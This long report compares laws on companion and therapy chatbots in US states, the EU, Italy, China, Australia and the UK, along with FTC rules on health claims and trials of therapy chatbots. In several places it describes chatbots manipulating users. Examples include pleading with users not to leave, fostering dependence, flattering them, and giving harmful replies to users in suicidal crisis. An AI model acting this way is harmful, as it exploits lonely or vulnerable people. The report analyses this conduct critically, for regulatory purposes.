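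NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported in September that some of the laws enacted this year will exempt most of the popular chatbots, but lawyers call several of the same laws the broadest in the country. Both can be right if a law's definition covers nearly every public chatbot and the law then exempts those built into another product. ChatGPT's own app would still be covered, while an assistant inside a search page or a messaging service might not be.

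The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Committee of Reference Amendment* proposed a narrower exemption, covering a feature inside other software only if its makers had not designed it to simulate emotional companionship or encourage dependence, and only if it was not part of a social media platform. Cynthia Montoya, whose daughter Juliana died by suicide at 13 after using chatbots on Character.AI, was among those who pressed Colorado's lawmakers for protection.

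In California, the cable industry opposed a bill on crisis responses because it used SB 243's definition of a companion chatbot, and asked for New York's definition instead. Consumer groups have a model law, EPIC's *People-First Chatbot Bill*, which treats chatbots as products and holds their makers responsible for the harm the chatbots cause.

The companies have a fair point that a bank's help page does not need a suicide protocol designed for virtual partners. But an exemption that depends on where a chatbot appears has little to do with risk, because a lonely teenager can confide in an assistant inside a messaging app as easily as in a standalone chatbot.

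### Duties towards every user

All twelve laws require the provider to tell users they are talking to AI. In New York the notice must appear at the start of an interaction, though no more than once a day, and again at least every three hours while the conversation continues, according to Counsel Stack's *§ 1702. Notifications* (2026). California requires a notice to adults only if a reasonable person would otherwise take the chatbot for a human, so a provider that calls its product "an AI friend" on every screen might never have to give them one.

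*2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) lists the intervals for other states. Colorado, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Rhode Island and Washington require a reminder to all users every three hours. Connecticut, Georgia, Hawaii and Washington require one every hour for minors. A provider could avoid tracking the differences between states by showing everyone hourly reminders, but given the doubts about whether reminders help, it has little reason to show adults more than the law requires.

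The other universal duty is to have a crisis protocol, a procedure for detecting signs of suicide or self-harm and responding to them. New York makes it unlawful to offer an AI companion without one. Under Counsel Stack's *§ 1701. Prohibitions and requirements* (2026), the protocol must include "reasonable efforts" to detect these signs and must refer the user to a crisis service such as the 988 hotline. California also requires the protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing suicidal content, and requires providers to publish its details on their websites. Tobey and colleagues report that some states extend the protocol to severe emotional crises, eating disorders or violence towards others. Hawaii specifies "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal thoughts.

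These laws mostly require providers to have a procedure and do not set a minimum detection rate. A provider whose software misses half of the users in danger might still argue that its efforts were reasonable.

AB 1988, the California bill that the cable industry opposed, would have required much more. After a second credible sign within 72 hours that a user intended harm, the chatbot would have had to stop talking to the user until a human reviewed the exchange. The bill is now inactive.

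### Minors and manipulative engagement

Ten of the twelve laws, all except Rhode Island's and New York's Article 47, add duties towards minors. In California, a provider that knows a user is a minor must disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images and sexual suggestions. Several newer laws also require parental controls and limit *manipulative engagement*, meaning techniques that keep a young user talking or make the user dependent. Tobey and colleagues' examples are offering points or rewards and discouraging a child from seeking help from adults. Axios' *Washington state considers sweeping new AI regulations* (2026) described Washington's bill in January as targeting techniques that "prolong an emotional relationship with the user".

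These limits protect minors. Adults who use the companion version of the example chatbot get the notice and the crisis referral, but these laws give them little protection if the chatbot, acting as a friend, begs them not to log off.

A provider's duties to minors depend on what it knows about a user's age, and the laws set different thresholds. California's duties begin when the provider actually knows that the user is a minor, while most of the later laws also apply if it has reason to know. Critics quoted by Transformer call the narrower standards a loophole, since a company can avoid asking users their age. Bagchi, by contrast, objects that no one can verify a minor's age without invading privacy. Both objections have force, because in practice a provider has to check every user to identify the children.

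Colorado's law requires commercially reasonable or generally accepted methods of estimating age. Georgia's requires an age estimate where that is proportionate to the risk that users will reach features that may produce sexually explicit content. In California, if a fifteen-year-old gives the example chatbot a true date of birth, the provider knows the user is a minor and the duties begin. The duties probably don't begin if the user gives a false date. In Colorado, asking for a date of birth without checking the answer is unlikely to count as a reasonable method.

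### Where some states go further

Washington requires providers to prevent a chatbot from expressly claiming to be human to any user, while several other states protect only minors from this claim. A notice at the top of the screen does not satisfy the rule if the chatbot then insists that it is a real woman in Seattle. The rule conflicts with the example chatbot's feature that lets users write its character. If an adult asks it to play a human and never break character, the provider must still prevent it from claiming to be human, at least once the user directly asks whether it is.

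Compliance with most laws on minors depends on what the provider did to prevent harm, but in Connecticut it depends on what the chatbot might do. A provider may not offer a companion to minors if it is "reasonably foreseeable" that the chatbot "is capable of" certain harmful interactions, including offering mental health services outside tightly defined exceptions. This standard is hard to meet because a language model can produce almost any kind of text if a user presses it long enough. A provider with good filters could show that harmful replies were rare, but they would still be foreseeable, especially if the provider's own tests had produced one. A strict reading of the law would therefore penalise thorough testing. A court may avoid that result by treating a well-guarded chatbot as incapable of the behaviour in any practical sense. Until one does, the safest course for companion apps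 in Connecticut is to exclude minors.

Oregon also requires the provider to offer "additional intervention" if a user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts after the chatbot has given them a hotline number. The provider must use "clinical best practices and expertise" to decide what that intervention should be. Showing the same number again would probably not be enough. A provider without clinicians on its staff will need to hire or consult some, and should record their advice because Oregonians can sue.

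Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act uses looser terms, and on 11 August 2026 the state's attorney general proposed rules to clarify them. The statute requires "technically feasible measures" against certain explicit sexual content for minors. It also requires "reasonable measures" against responses that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". Under sections 11.3 and 11.4 of the proposed rules, the attorney general would consider which safeguards were available and how well they worked. The office would also consider whether the provider tested and monitored its chatbot, corrected the problems it found, and documented all this. The public had until 26 October to comment.

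Colorado's approach to testing is the opposite of Connecticut's, because a provider that finds a fault, fixes it and keeps the record has evidence in its favour. Tobey and colleagues expect regulators and courts elsewhere to look to Colorado's final rules, since no other state has comparable guidance on similar wording. The provider of the example chatbot could run a few hundred scripted conversations in which a supposed fourteen-year-old says that nobody else understands her. It could then count the replies that encourage her to rely on the chatbot alone, and repeat the test after every change of model.

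### Reports, lawsuits and penalties

From 1 July 2027, providers in California must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. They must give the number of crisis referrals in the previous calendar year and describe their protocols, and the office will publish the data. Colorado and Oregon also require annual reports. Referral counts will be hard to interpret, since a low figure may mean that few users were in danger or that the software failed to detect those who were.

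In California, a person who suffers an actual injury from a violation can sue for an injunction, legal fees and the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation. Oregon also sets damages at $1,000 per violation, and Washington allows private suits, according to Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026). New York leaves enforcement of Article 47 to its attorney general. The New York State Senate's *§ 1703. Enforcement* (2025) caps penalties at $15,000 per day for failing to give notice or have a crisis protocol, and the money goes to a suicide prevention fund.

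The companion version of the example chatbot has no notice that it is not human. Suppose that it has no crisis protocol either. If the attorney general can charge each failure separately, the maximum penalties are:

| Time in breach | Notice missing | Notice and protocol missing |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| One year | $5,475,000 | $10,950,000 |

The coach and the therapist would face the same maximum penalty if the law covers them, and the general assistant would probably face none. If the million weekly users are spread across the states like the American population, about 58,000 live in New York. A year without the notice could then cost about $94 for each New York user, or roughly $8 a month, which could take all the income from a cheap subscription. Multiplying the daily penalty by the number of New York users would give $870 million a day, but the statute sets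 the penalty by the day, which suggests that the legislature did not intend this.

California's law could prove more expensive, even though it sets a smaller amount per violation. About 116,000 of the weekly users would live there, and one violation for each, at $1,000, would come to $116 million. Actual liability would be far lower, because each claimant has to show an injury and a missing notice hurts few people. Those who can show an injury are likely to be users for whom a crisis protocol failed, and their actual damages may be far more than $1,000.

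### New York and California in the autumn of 2026

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a second law, the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), on 28 October 2026. It adds an Article 48, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and leaves Article 47 in place. It defines a "covered AI companion" as any generative AI system that converses in natural language and gives ongoing, adaptive responses, which includes all four versions of the example chatbot. An efficiency tool is exempt only if it cannot respond on other topics, so describing a general assistant as an efficiency tool no longer exempts it.

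The law bans twelve "unsafe" features for users under 18. Some bans cover plainly dangerous output, such as sexually explicit material, encouragement of self-harm or disordered eating, and advice to keep the conversations secret. Others cover ordinary parts of companionship. The chatbot may not suggest that it is human or has feelings, imply a personal or professional relationship with the user, offer personal opinions, flatter the user, or ask unprompted questions about emotions. It may not use what a minor told it about health or personal matters in an earlier session or more than twelve hours before. The attorney general can add features to the list by regulation.

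An "AI friend" that followed these rules could offer minors little friendship. The names "AI coach" and "AI therapist" imply a professional relationship. Even a general assistant would not be allowed to remember from one day to the next that a sixteen-year-old has diabetes.

New York's limit on memory may also work against the law's purpose. Read literally, it would stop a chatbot from considering that a teenager had mentioned suicide the day before. Colorado, Georgia and Oregon, by contrast, require providers to respond more strongly when a user shows repeated signs of crisis. New York's attorney general could resolve this by treating safety monitoring as separate from the conversation, but the text makes no such exception.

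The provider may offer the banned features only after using an approved method to determine that the user is not a minor. This requirement closes the loophole that critics found in other states, even though the law defines a "covered minor" as someone the provider actually knows to be a minor. Until the state's rules on age checks are in effect, a user's own claim to be an adult is not enough. The provider must offer more than one method, including one that needs no government identification or keeps the user anonymous, and must generally delete the age data right after the check. The example chatbot's unchecked date of birth fails this requirement in every version. Its provider would have to check the ages of all 58,000 New Yorkers or remove the features for all of them.

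Penalties reach $25,000 per violation, and a court can order the provider to give up profits and destroy unlawfully obtained data and the algorithms trained on it. If each minor counted as one violation, penalties for a hundred minors could reach $2.5 million.

Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, called the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" (Levy, 2026, *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum, a policy group, told Levy that several categories are broadly worded or undefined, which makes it unclear where ordinary responsiveness ends. For example, "Good question" might count as flattery, and saying which of two essay titles is better might count as a personal opinion. Because these bans restrict what a chatbot may express, a provider could also raise the free-speech arguments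 that followed *Chiles v. Salazar*.

A law that California Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess the risks to children, show how they tried to eliminate them, and submit to an independent audit of their compliance. Developers must therefore identify the dangers themselves, whereas New York gives them a list of things their chatbots may not do. An audit can catch problems that legislators didn't foresee, but it depends heavily on the auditor. California's approach also gives parents fewer specific rules to cite when a particular conversation goes wrong.

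### Congress and pre-emption

A federal law could replace these state rules (*pre-emption*) or set a minimum that states may exceed. By late August 2026, according to Gluck and Fryc's tracker, the House had passed the KIDS Act, which includes a notice every three hours that the chatbot is not human. The CHATBOT Act and the Youth AI Privacy Act had each cleared a Senate committee. The GUARD Act, introduced in October 2025, would go furthest by barring companies from providing companion chatbots to minors at all. None of these bills appears to have become law by early December 2026.

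President Trump has tried to restrain the states without waiting for Congress. An executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that it considers too burdensome, and it allows federal agencies to withhold some funding from states that keep them, as ABA Journal's *Just like a bad suitor, AI personalities can be dangerous* explains. The order cannot repeal a state statute. It can lead to lawsuits, but to block a statute, a court would have to find that it conflicts with federal law or the Constitution. The federal legislation proposed in the order would leave state child-safety laws in place, which would protect much of what the twelve states have enacted, though perhaps not the duties towards adults.

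Large companies have pressed for federal pre-emption while also working on the state bills. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Industry Girds for New Battle to Block State AI Rules* (2025) reported that OpenAI, Meta and Google were lobbying the White House and Congress to stop states from regulating AI. Connecticut and Colorado treat testing differently, which makes the companies' complaint about inconsistent rules easier to accept. But a weak federal law that displaced the states' laws would leave users with less protection than they have now.

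Brian McGinnis, a lawyer at Barnes & Thornburg, told the ABA Journal that the executive order would not stop the states from legislating and might push them towards narrower laws about specific harms. The states did continue, as he predicted, but New York's new definition is far wider than its old one. A provider cannot wait for the federal government to settle the matter, because Article 48 and the laws of Colorado, Oregon and Washington state all take effect on 1 January 2027.

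## Checking the rules outside the United States

An American provider whose app can be downloaded abroad also has to check foreign law. The EU bans AI that manipulates people and requires chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Italy used EU data protection law to block Replika. China has written rules specifically for chatbots that offer emotional company. Australia regulates these chatbots as possible sources of material unsuitable for children. The United Kingdom covers a chatbot only if it also works like a social network, a search engine or a pornography site.

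### Manipulation and disclosure in the EU

The EU's AI Act of 2024 applies to any provider that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based. Most of its obligations concern "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. *Regulating Artificial Intimacy* (Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello, 2026) describes companion chatbots as having been "low-risk" under the Act, with only the basic transparency duties of Article 50. This omits Article 5, which bans certain practices by any AI system.

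Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since 2 February 2025, bans systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques" to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A provider can break the rule without intending to distort behaviour if its system has that effect. A separate ban covers systems that exploit a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It also requires distorted behaviour and actual or likely significant harm, but it doesn't require deception.

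Because these bans require significant harm, they don't cover much of what people dislike about companion chatbots. Suppose the example chatbot, as a companion, tells a user who wants to go to bed that it will be miserable without her. This is manipulative, but an hour's lost sleep is not significant harm. A regulator would have a better case if such messages had continued for months and the user had given up her job or her treatment. Loneliness is also not on the list of vulnerabilities. A long-term mental illness can count as a disability, so the ban could protect a user with chronic depression, but probably not one who is lonely after a divorce.

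The Act's preamble says the bans should not affect lawful psychological treatment that follows medical standards. That helps an authorised therapy product but not an app that is merely described as a therapist.

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are dealing with AI, at the latest when they first interact with it. The European Commission's November 2025 proposal to postpone parts of the Act did not change this duty. Unlike New York's law, Article 50 does not require a reminder every three hours. It also requires no notice if a "reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect" person would find it obvious in the circumstances that they are dealing with AI. All four store descriptions of the example chatbot contain the word "AI", so its provider could argue that no further notice is necessary. But the people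 most likely to be confused are not especially observant or circumspect, and a one-line notice is easy to add.

EU consumer law has no rule specifically for companion chatbots, but the 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits misleading and aggressive selling and takes account of consumers who are vulnerable because of illness, age or credulity. The Commission planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in the last quarter of 2026. The act would target addictive and manipulative design and could cover companion apps. In November 2025 the European Parliament passed a non-binding resolution calling for a minimum age of 16 for social media and AI companions, with access from 13 if parents agree. The Commission is still collecting evidence, and its research centre began studying young people's use of chatbots only in July 2026, according to *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for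 Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim and colleagues, 2026).

### Italy's action against Replika

Italy used the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's law on personal data, rather than wait for rules on AI. The GDPR applies to chatbots because users share personal information with them.

The *Provvedimento del 2 febbraio 2023* is an urgent order by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante per la protezione dei dati personali, against Luka, the San Francisco company that runs Replika. Journalists had tested the app and reported risks to children and emotionally fragile people. The authority confirmed that Replika asked new users only for a name, an email address and a gender. The app did not block users even when they said they were children. Reviewers in the app stores complained of sexually inappropriate replies. The privacy policy did not explain how the company used children's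 data, and Luka could not rely on a contract with children because Italian law does not allow minors to make such contracts.

The order also noted that Luka advertised Replika as able to improve users' mood, calm their anxiety and teach them to control stress. The authority found that these features could increase the risk to vulnerable people because they affect a person's mood. Wording that would help a provider stay outside American device law therefore counted against Luka in Italy. The authority told Luka to immediately stop processing the data of users in Italy, and the company blocked the app there.

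In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the order on six conditions. Luka had to:

- show users an updated privacy policy before they registered;
- add an age check to every registration page;
- impose a waiting period so that a child who was refused could not simply enter another date of birth;
- make it easy for users to see, correct and delete their data;
- plan a process for keeping out under-18s, possibly by analysing their language;
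- plan a way for users to report inappropriate replies.

Luka said in July that it had met all six requirements. It set the waiting period at 24 hours and promised Italian users a free version and a paid "romantic" version without sexual content. For the paid version, a payment card would serve as a further age check.

The Garante then continued investigating how the service had operated on 2 February 2023. It sent Luka formal charges in February 2024, and the company neither replied nor asked for a hearing. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* found three groups of violations. Luka had not identified a legal basis for each use of personal data, including the development of its language model. Its privacy policy was incomplete, misleading and available only in English. Luka had also taken no measures to keep children out of a service that it said was for adults.

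The authority dropped a charge that Luka had failed to obtain valid consent from children, because Replika "was not, and is not, offered to minors". This seems inconsistent with the 2023 order, according to which the terms of service allowed users under 18 with a parent's permission. But because the service was described as adults-only, any data Luka held about a child was more than the service needed, which was itself a violation.

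Luka's new age checks still had faults in 2025. A child who had registered with a false date of birth could later enter the true one and keep the account. The 24-hour wait did not work in a browser's private mode. If a user said explicitly that they were under 18, the app only asked them to confirm that they were over 18. The Garante gave Luka thirty days to correct these faults and the remaining problems in its privacy policy.

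The Garante's press release of 19 May 2025, *AI*, announced the €5 million fine and a new investigation into how Luka trains the model behind Replika. Luka has challenged the decision in court, and no judgment appears to have been reported by early December 2026.

In a related case, the Court of Rome annulled the Garante's €15 million fine against OpenAI on appeal in March 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority's order* explains that the court considered only the first of OpenAI's ten grounds, that the Garante had no power to decide the case. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company with an establishment in the EU is supervised mainly by the data protection authority of the country where it is established. OpenAI had set up an Irish company in February 2024, nine months before the fine.

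Luka had made a similar argument, claiming that its staff in the Netherlands made decisions about data. The Garante rejected it because Luka provided no company name, address or registration, and was based in San Francisco according to its terms. Unless Luka can produce better evidence in court, OpenAI's victory will not help it much.

The 2023 block probably protected users more than the fine did. Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) reports that OpenAI added an age check and a way to opt out of training within weeks of a similar block on ChatGPT. Luka also added its age check only after the Garante intervened. The threat of losing a national market brought these changes within months, whereas the fine took more than two years and is still in dispute. But the GDPR regulates what a company does with data. Although the Garante could act on missing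 age checks, its decision does not address whether a chatbot may encourage an adult to depend on it.

### China's rules on emotional interaction

China has addressed dependence directly. On 27 December 2025, its internet regulator published a draft regulation that Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* describes as a response to "AI companion addiction". The final Measures, issued by five government bodies on 10 April 2026, took effect on 15 July.

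The Cyberspace Administration of China's draft, *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)* (2025), covered any AI service for the public that simulates human personality, thinking and communication to interact emotionally with people. A Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), shows that the final text also requires the interaction to be "sustained". One sympathetic reply from a help desk, which the draft might have covered, would therefore fall outside the final definition. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists services that are excluded if they involve no ongoing emotional interaction, including customer service, work assistants and education.

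Under the Measures, a provider may not flatter users excessively, induce emotional dependence or damage their real relationships. It may not design the service to replace social contact, and it must let users leave and not try to keep them talking. If a user shows signs of excessive dependence, the provider must remind the user that the content comes from AI and display a notice after every two hours of continuous use. The Measures prohibit for all adults what most American states prohibit only for minors, but they do not specify how much flattery is excessive.

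In a crisis, the provider must do more than give out a hotline number. If a user shows extreme emotions, the chatbot must respond with calming content and encourage the user to seek help. If the provider detects a threat to life, such as suicidal intent, it must intervene and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. The draft would have required a human to take over the conversation in such cases. Providers must collect the contact details at registration, so even people who turn to a chatbot for privacy have to name someone the company may call. This could save lives, but it could also keep people from mentioning suicide.

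The rules for minors are stricter. No one under 18 may have a virtual partner or a virtual family member. Children under 14 need a guardian's consent for any other service of this kind. Providers must identify minors and move them to a special mode with time limits. In this mode, parents can receive safety alerts, read summaries of use, block particular characters and limit spending.

Older people receive milder protection. The draft would have banned chatbots from imitating an older user's relatives. The final rules require guidance on healthy use, prominent warnings and prompt responses to requests for help, according to Latham & Watkins' summary.

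In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, an article in Sun Yat-sen University's social science journal, Dong and Wang (2026) criticise the Measures for using a single criterion to decide who is vulnerable, and propose adding users' mental condition. The objection is sensible because the special protections depend on age, so a healthy seventy-year-old receives more of them than a depressed forty-year-old. But to apply the proposal, a provider would have to assess every user's mental health, which most companion apps say they do not do.

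Providers must also complete a safety assessment and file it with the provincial regulator before launch, and again on reaching one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. These thresholds were already in the draft, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI*. App stores must check that an app has completed the procedure before they list it. Where no other law sets a penalty, the maximum fine for serious violations is 100,000 yuan, about $15,000, which is the maximum for a single day under New York's Article 47. The limit doubles if someone's life or health is harmed. The authorities can also order the service to close, which is a stronger sanction.

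Latham & Watkins thinks the Measures probably do not apply to providers based outside China, because the text does not mention such providers. An American company would need to study the rules closely if it launched a Chinese version of its chatbot through a local business.

### Australia's online safety codes

In Australia, industry associations draft safety codes, which become enforceable when the eSafety Commissioner, the national online safety regulator, registers them. The code that matters most for companion chatbots covers "designated internet services", a broad category that includes most apps and websites other than social media and messaging. The commissioner registered it in September 2025, and it took effect on 9 March 2026.

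The code aims to keep children away from pornography, extreme violence and material that encourages suicide, self-harm or disordered eating. A provider must assess the risk that its chatbot will generate such material for a child in Australia. If the risk is high, the provider must check users' ages or prevent the chatbot from producing the material for children. A provider that disobeys a direction to comply can face a penalty of up to A$49.5 million.

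In October 2025, before the code took effect, the commissioner's office sent legal notices to four providers of companion chatbots, including the companies behind Character.AI and Nomi, requiring them to explain how they protected children.

Fraser and colleagues divide the rules on companion chatbots into three groups. "Locks and blocks" restrict access and content, relational measures address unhealthy relationships with a chatbot, and accountability measures make providers assess and report risks. They rate Australia as strong on restrictions and very strong on accountability, but want more relational measures. The gap is serious because a chatbot could persuade a fifteen-year-old to stop seeing her friends without generating anything that the code restricts. Fraser and colleagues propose addressing it with a general duty of care for providers.

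### Britain's Online Safety Act

The United Kingdom's Online Safety Act became law in 2023, but Parliament designed it mainly for social media and search engines. Ofcom, the regulator, explained in November 2024 how it applies to generative AI. A chatbot service falls under the Act in any of these cases:

- users can share the chatbot's output, or chatbots they have made, with other users of the service;
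- the chatbot searches several websites or databases to answer questions;
- it can generate pornographic material.

A service like Character.AI, where people publish characters for others to use, meets the first condition. An app in which each person talks privately to one virtual friend may meet none of the conditions, even if the conversations are regularly about suicide.

Providers of user-to-user and search services must assess and reduce the risk of illegal content, including encouragement of suicide. If children are likely to use a service, its provider must also protect them from legal but harmful content, such as the promotion of eating disorders. A service that provides pornography must use highly effective age checks. Ofcom can impose fines of up to £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

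In February 2026 the government announced that it would close the gap by making all chatbot providers comply with the Act's duties on illegal content, using powers added to a crime bill then before Parliament. In March it began consulting on further protection for children, including possible restrictions on their use of chatbots. The extended duties would cover a private companion that encourages a user to kill himself, but not one that tells him nobody else will ever understand him, because that is not illegal.

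### What triggers the duties

None of these laws depends mainly on what the provider calls its chatbot:

| Law | What triggers the duties | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | Manipulation or exploitation likely to cause significant harm | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Direct interaction with people | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
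| GDPR | Use of personal data | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |
| China's Measures | Human-like personality and sustained emotional interaction | 200,000 yuan |
| Australia's code | Risk of exposing children to restricted material | A$49.5 million |
| UK Online Safety Act | Sharing between users, search or pornography | £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue |

For the three EU entries, the limit is normally the higher of the two amounts, but under the AI Act it is the lower one for small companies.

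The features that trigger the British rules are weak indicators of danger. China's test is better because it depends on whether a chatbot offers the kind of conversation in which people become attached. But it excludes work assistants as if they were safer than companions, which is only partly true. Liao and colleagues, most of whom work for Singapore's media regulator, ran 960 simulated conversations between chatbots and users in a suicidal crisis, and used another language model to count the harmful responses. Companion apps averaged 15.1 per conversation and general-purpose chatbots 5.0. But the general-purpose Grok 4.3 averaged 12.0, compared with 2.1 for GPT-5.5 and 1.4 for Claude Sonnet 5. The figures may differ elsewhere, because the study used characters and slang from Singapore. Even so, a law that exempted all general-purpose assistants would treat Grok and Claude alike. Australia's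 risk assessment can distinguish between them if providers carry it out honestly.

The provider's description still has some influence, and for the example chatbot it matters most in China. Chinese rules clearly cover the companion. They probably also cover the stress coach and the therapist, because both offer continuing emotional support. The general assistant is probably exempt if it only helps with emails, trips and bills. If its memory and a user's instructions made it a nightly confidant, the exemption would be doubtful.

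In the EU, all four versions must disclose that they are AI, and the GDPR applies equally to all of them. The therapist version would also be a high-risk system under the AI Act, because it is a medical device that needs outside certification, though the obligations for such devices do not yet apply. Advertising it to people with depression could make exploitation easier to prove, since the provider would know that they are vulnerable. The companion version is more likely to breach the ban on manipulation if it pleads with users to stay.

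In Australia, the description would affect the risk assessment, but it would not exempt any version. In Britain, changing the description alone would make no difference. The Online Safety Act would cover even the general assistant if the provider added web search. It would not cover the companion until users could share their characters or the companion could generate pornography.

Renaming the chatbot would not make it acceptable to ask users for their date of birth without checking it, either. In 2025, Italy found fault with Replika's age checks, even though they went further than that.

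## Making claims that the evidence supports

The law on deceptive advertising applies to a chatbot however it is described, even if the chatbot falls outside device law, licensing law and the companion statutes. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces this law nationally, and the states have similar statutes. A provider must have evidence for a claim before publishing it, and the evidence for a claim that a chatbot relieves depression must include a clinical trial.

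### How the FTC reads an advertisement

Under the FTC's policy statement on deception (1983), a practice that is likely to mislead reasonable consumers is deceptive only if it is also *material*, meaning likely to affect what they choose or do. The agency need not show that the practice actually misled anyone. It presumes that express claims are material, and considers other claims material if they significantly involve health or safety.

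A company needs evidence for the *net impression* its product gives, which comes from the product's name, pictures and layout as well as its sentences. For a chatbot, much of the inventory described earlier contributes to this impression. If reasonable people could understand a claim in several ways, the company needs evidence for each meaning. "AI therapist" could mean a program that talks like a therapist, one that helps as much as a therapist, or one that a therapist supervises. The therapist version of the example chatbot fits only the first meaning.

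When a company aims its advertising at a particular group, the FTC considers how an ordinary member of that group would understand it. The FTC gives the examples of children, the elderly and the terminally ill, the last of whom may be especially susceptible to claims of a cure. A provider that advertises to people with depression should expect the FTC to judge its claims in the same way. The provider is not liable for every outlandish misreading, and it may use exaggeration that nobody takes seriously, such as "the friendliest AI on Earth", but calling a chatbot "proven" is a factual claim.

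Companies are as responsible for what they imply as for what they state. The FTC staff's 2022 *Health Products Compliance Guidance*, which covers health apps, gives the example of a supplement called "Cold Away". Its advertisement promises only a healthy nose and throat in winter, but the name and the pictures of people sneezing imply that it prevents colds, so the seller needs evidence that it does. The seller of a stress-coaching chatbot called "Panic Away" would likewise need evidence for what the name implies.

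The FDA's distinction between wellness claims and disease claims gives a provider little protection if it lacks evidence for its claims. Even if the FDA accepts "may help living well with anxiety", the provider still needs evidence of the benefit, because FTC staff consider "may" and "helps" too vague to convey to consumers that the evidence is weak.

In another example from the guidance, the store listing for a smartphone app promises that flashing lights will improve acne. Just below, in the same size of print, a notice describes the app as "for entertainment purposes only" and not intended to treat any disease. FTC staff consider the notice ineffective because it contradicts the claim. The entertainment notice for the therapist version of the example chatbot has the same defect, and it is also buried in the terms of service. A disclosure can clarify an ambiguous claim, but it fails if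 a "significant minority" of consumers are still misled.

### The evidence a health claim needs

Health claims need "competent and reliable scientific evidence", which means research that qualified people conducted objectively, using methods their field accepts. According to the guidance, this will generally be a randomised controlled trial. Customer surveys and testimonials are never enough, even if sincere. If users of a bedtime app report that their insomnia disappeared within a week, the company still needs scientific evidence to claim that the app treats insomnia.

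The FTC's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims* is stricter about serious diseases. To claim that a product treats one, a company must have at least one randomised, well-controlled trial of that product, with statistically significant results on valid measures. Neither participants nor researchers should know who is receiving the treatment, unless the company can show that this is impossible. The notice's examples of serious diseases are heart disease, cancer, arthritis and erectile dysfunction. It does not mention depression, which seems at least as serious as erectile dysfunction. To call a product "clinically proven", a company needs evidence that would satisfy scientists in the relevant field.

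Some lawyers dispute how far the FTC can insist on trials. Its guidance is not binding law, and *Misguided*, an article from the law firm Kelley Drye, accuses the agency of using it to tighten a previously flexible standard. The FTC has since acknowledged that not every health claim needs a trial, according to NutraIngredients-USA's *FTC 'clarifies' claims substantiation of Health Products Compliance Guidance* (2023). This could help the stress coach's provider, who might show that experts accept other evidence for relaxation exercises. It is unlikely to help the provider of the therapist version, because psychiatrists and psychologists judge depression treatments by trials.

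### Trials of therapy chatbots

The best-known trial tested Dartmouth's Therabot, which its team developed using expert-written dialogues between therapists and patients. *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, by Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and their colleagues, reports on 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. The Therabot group received daily prompts for four weeks and could keep using the chatbot for another four. Their symptoms improved significantly more than those of the waiting-list group at both four and eight weeks.

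Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that among Therabot's users, symptoms fell on average by 51% for depression and 31% for anxiety, while concerns about weight and body image fell by 19%. These figures measure change since the start of the trial. People often improve while waiting for treatment, so an advertisement promising that Therabot halves depression would exaggerate its effect. The FTC's guidance gives the similar example of a nutritional shake for arthritis, whose users improved during a trial but no more than the control group did.

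The FDA's advisers doubted that a waiting list makes a good comparison, and Heinz and colleagues themselves recommend an active one in future trials.

During the trial, staff monitored Therabot's conversations, intervened 15 times over safety concerns such as suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, including medical advice. At that rate, a million users would need about 140,000 safety interventions over the same period. Michael Heinz, who led the study, concluded that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously" in mental health.

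A larger trial followed in 2026. Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, in *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list. After twelve weeks, Kai's users scored 2.15 points lower than students on the waiting list on a 21-point anxiety scale and 1.99 points lower on a 27-point depression scale. Post-traumatic stress symptoms did not differ between the groups.

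Kai also did better than group therapy on anxiety, by 2.17 points. This was almost the same as its advantage over waiting for help, which means that students in group therapy ended up no less anxious than students who were still waiting. Reichman University's press release, *Therapy at your fingertips*, presents the result as outperforming human-led treatment, but that treatment had no apparent effect on anxiety in this trial. On depression, Kai did not do significantly better than group therapy.

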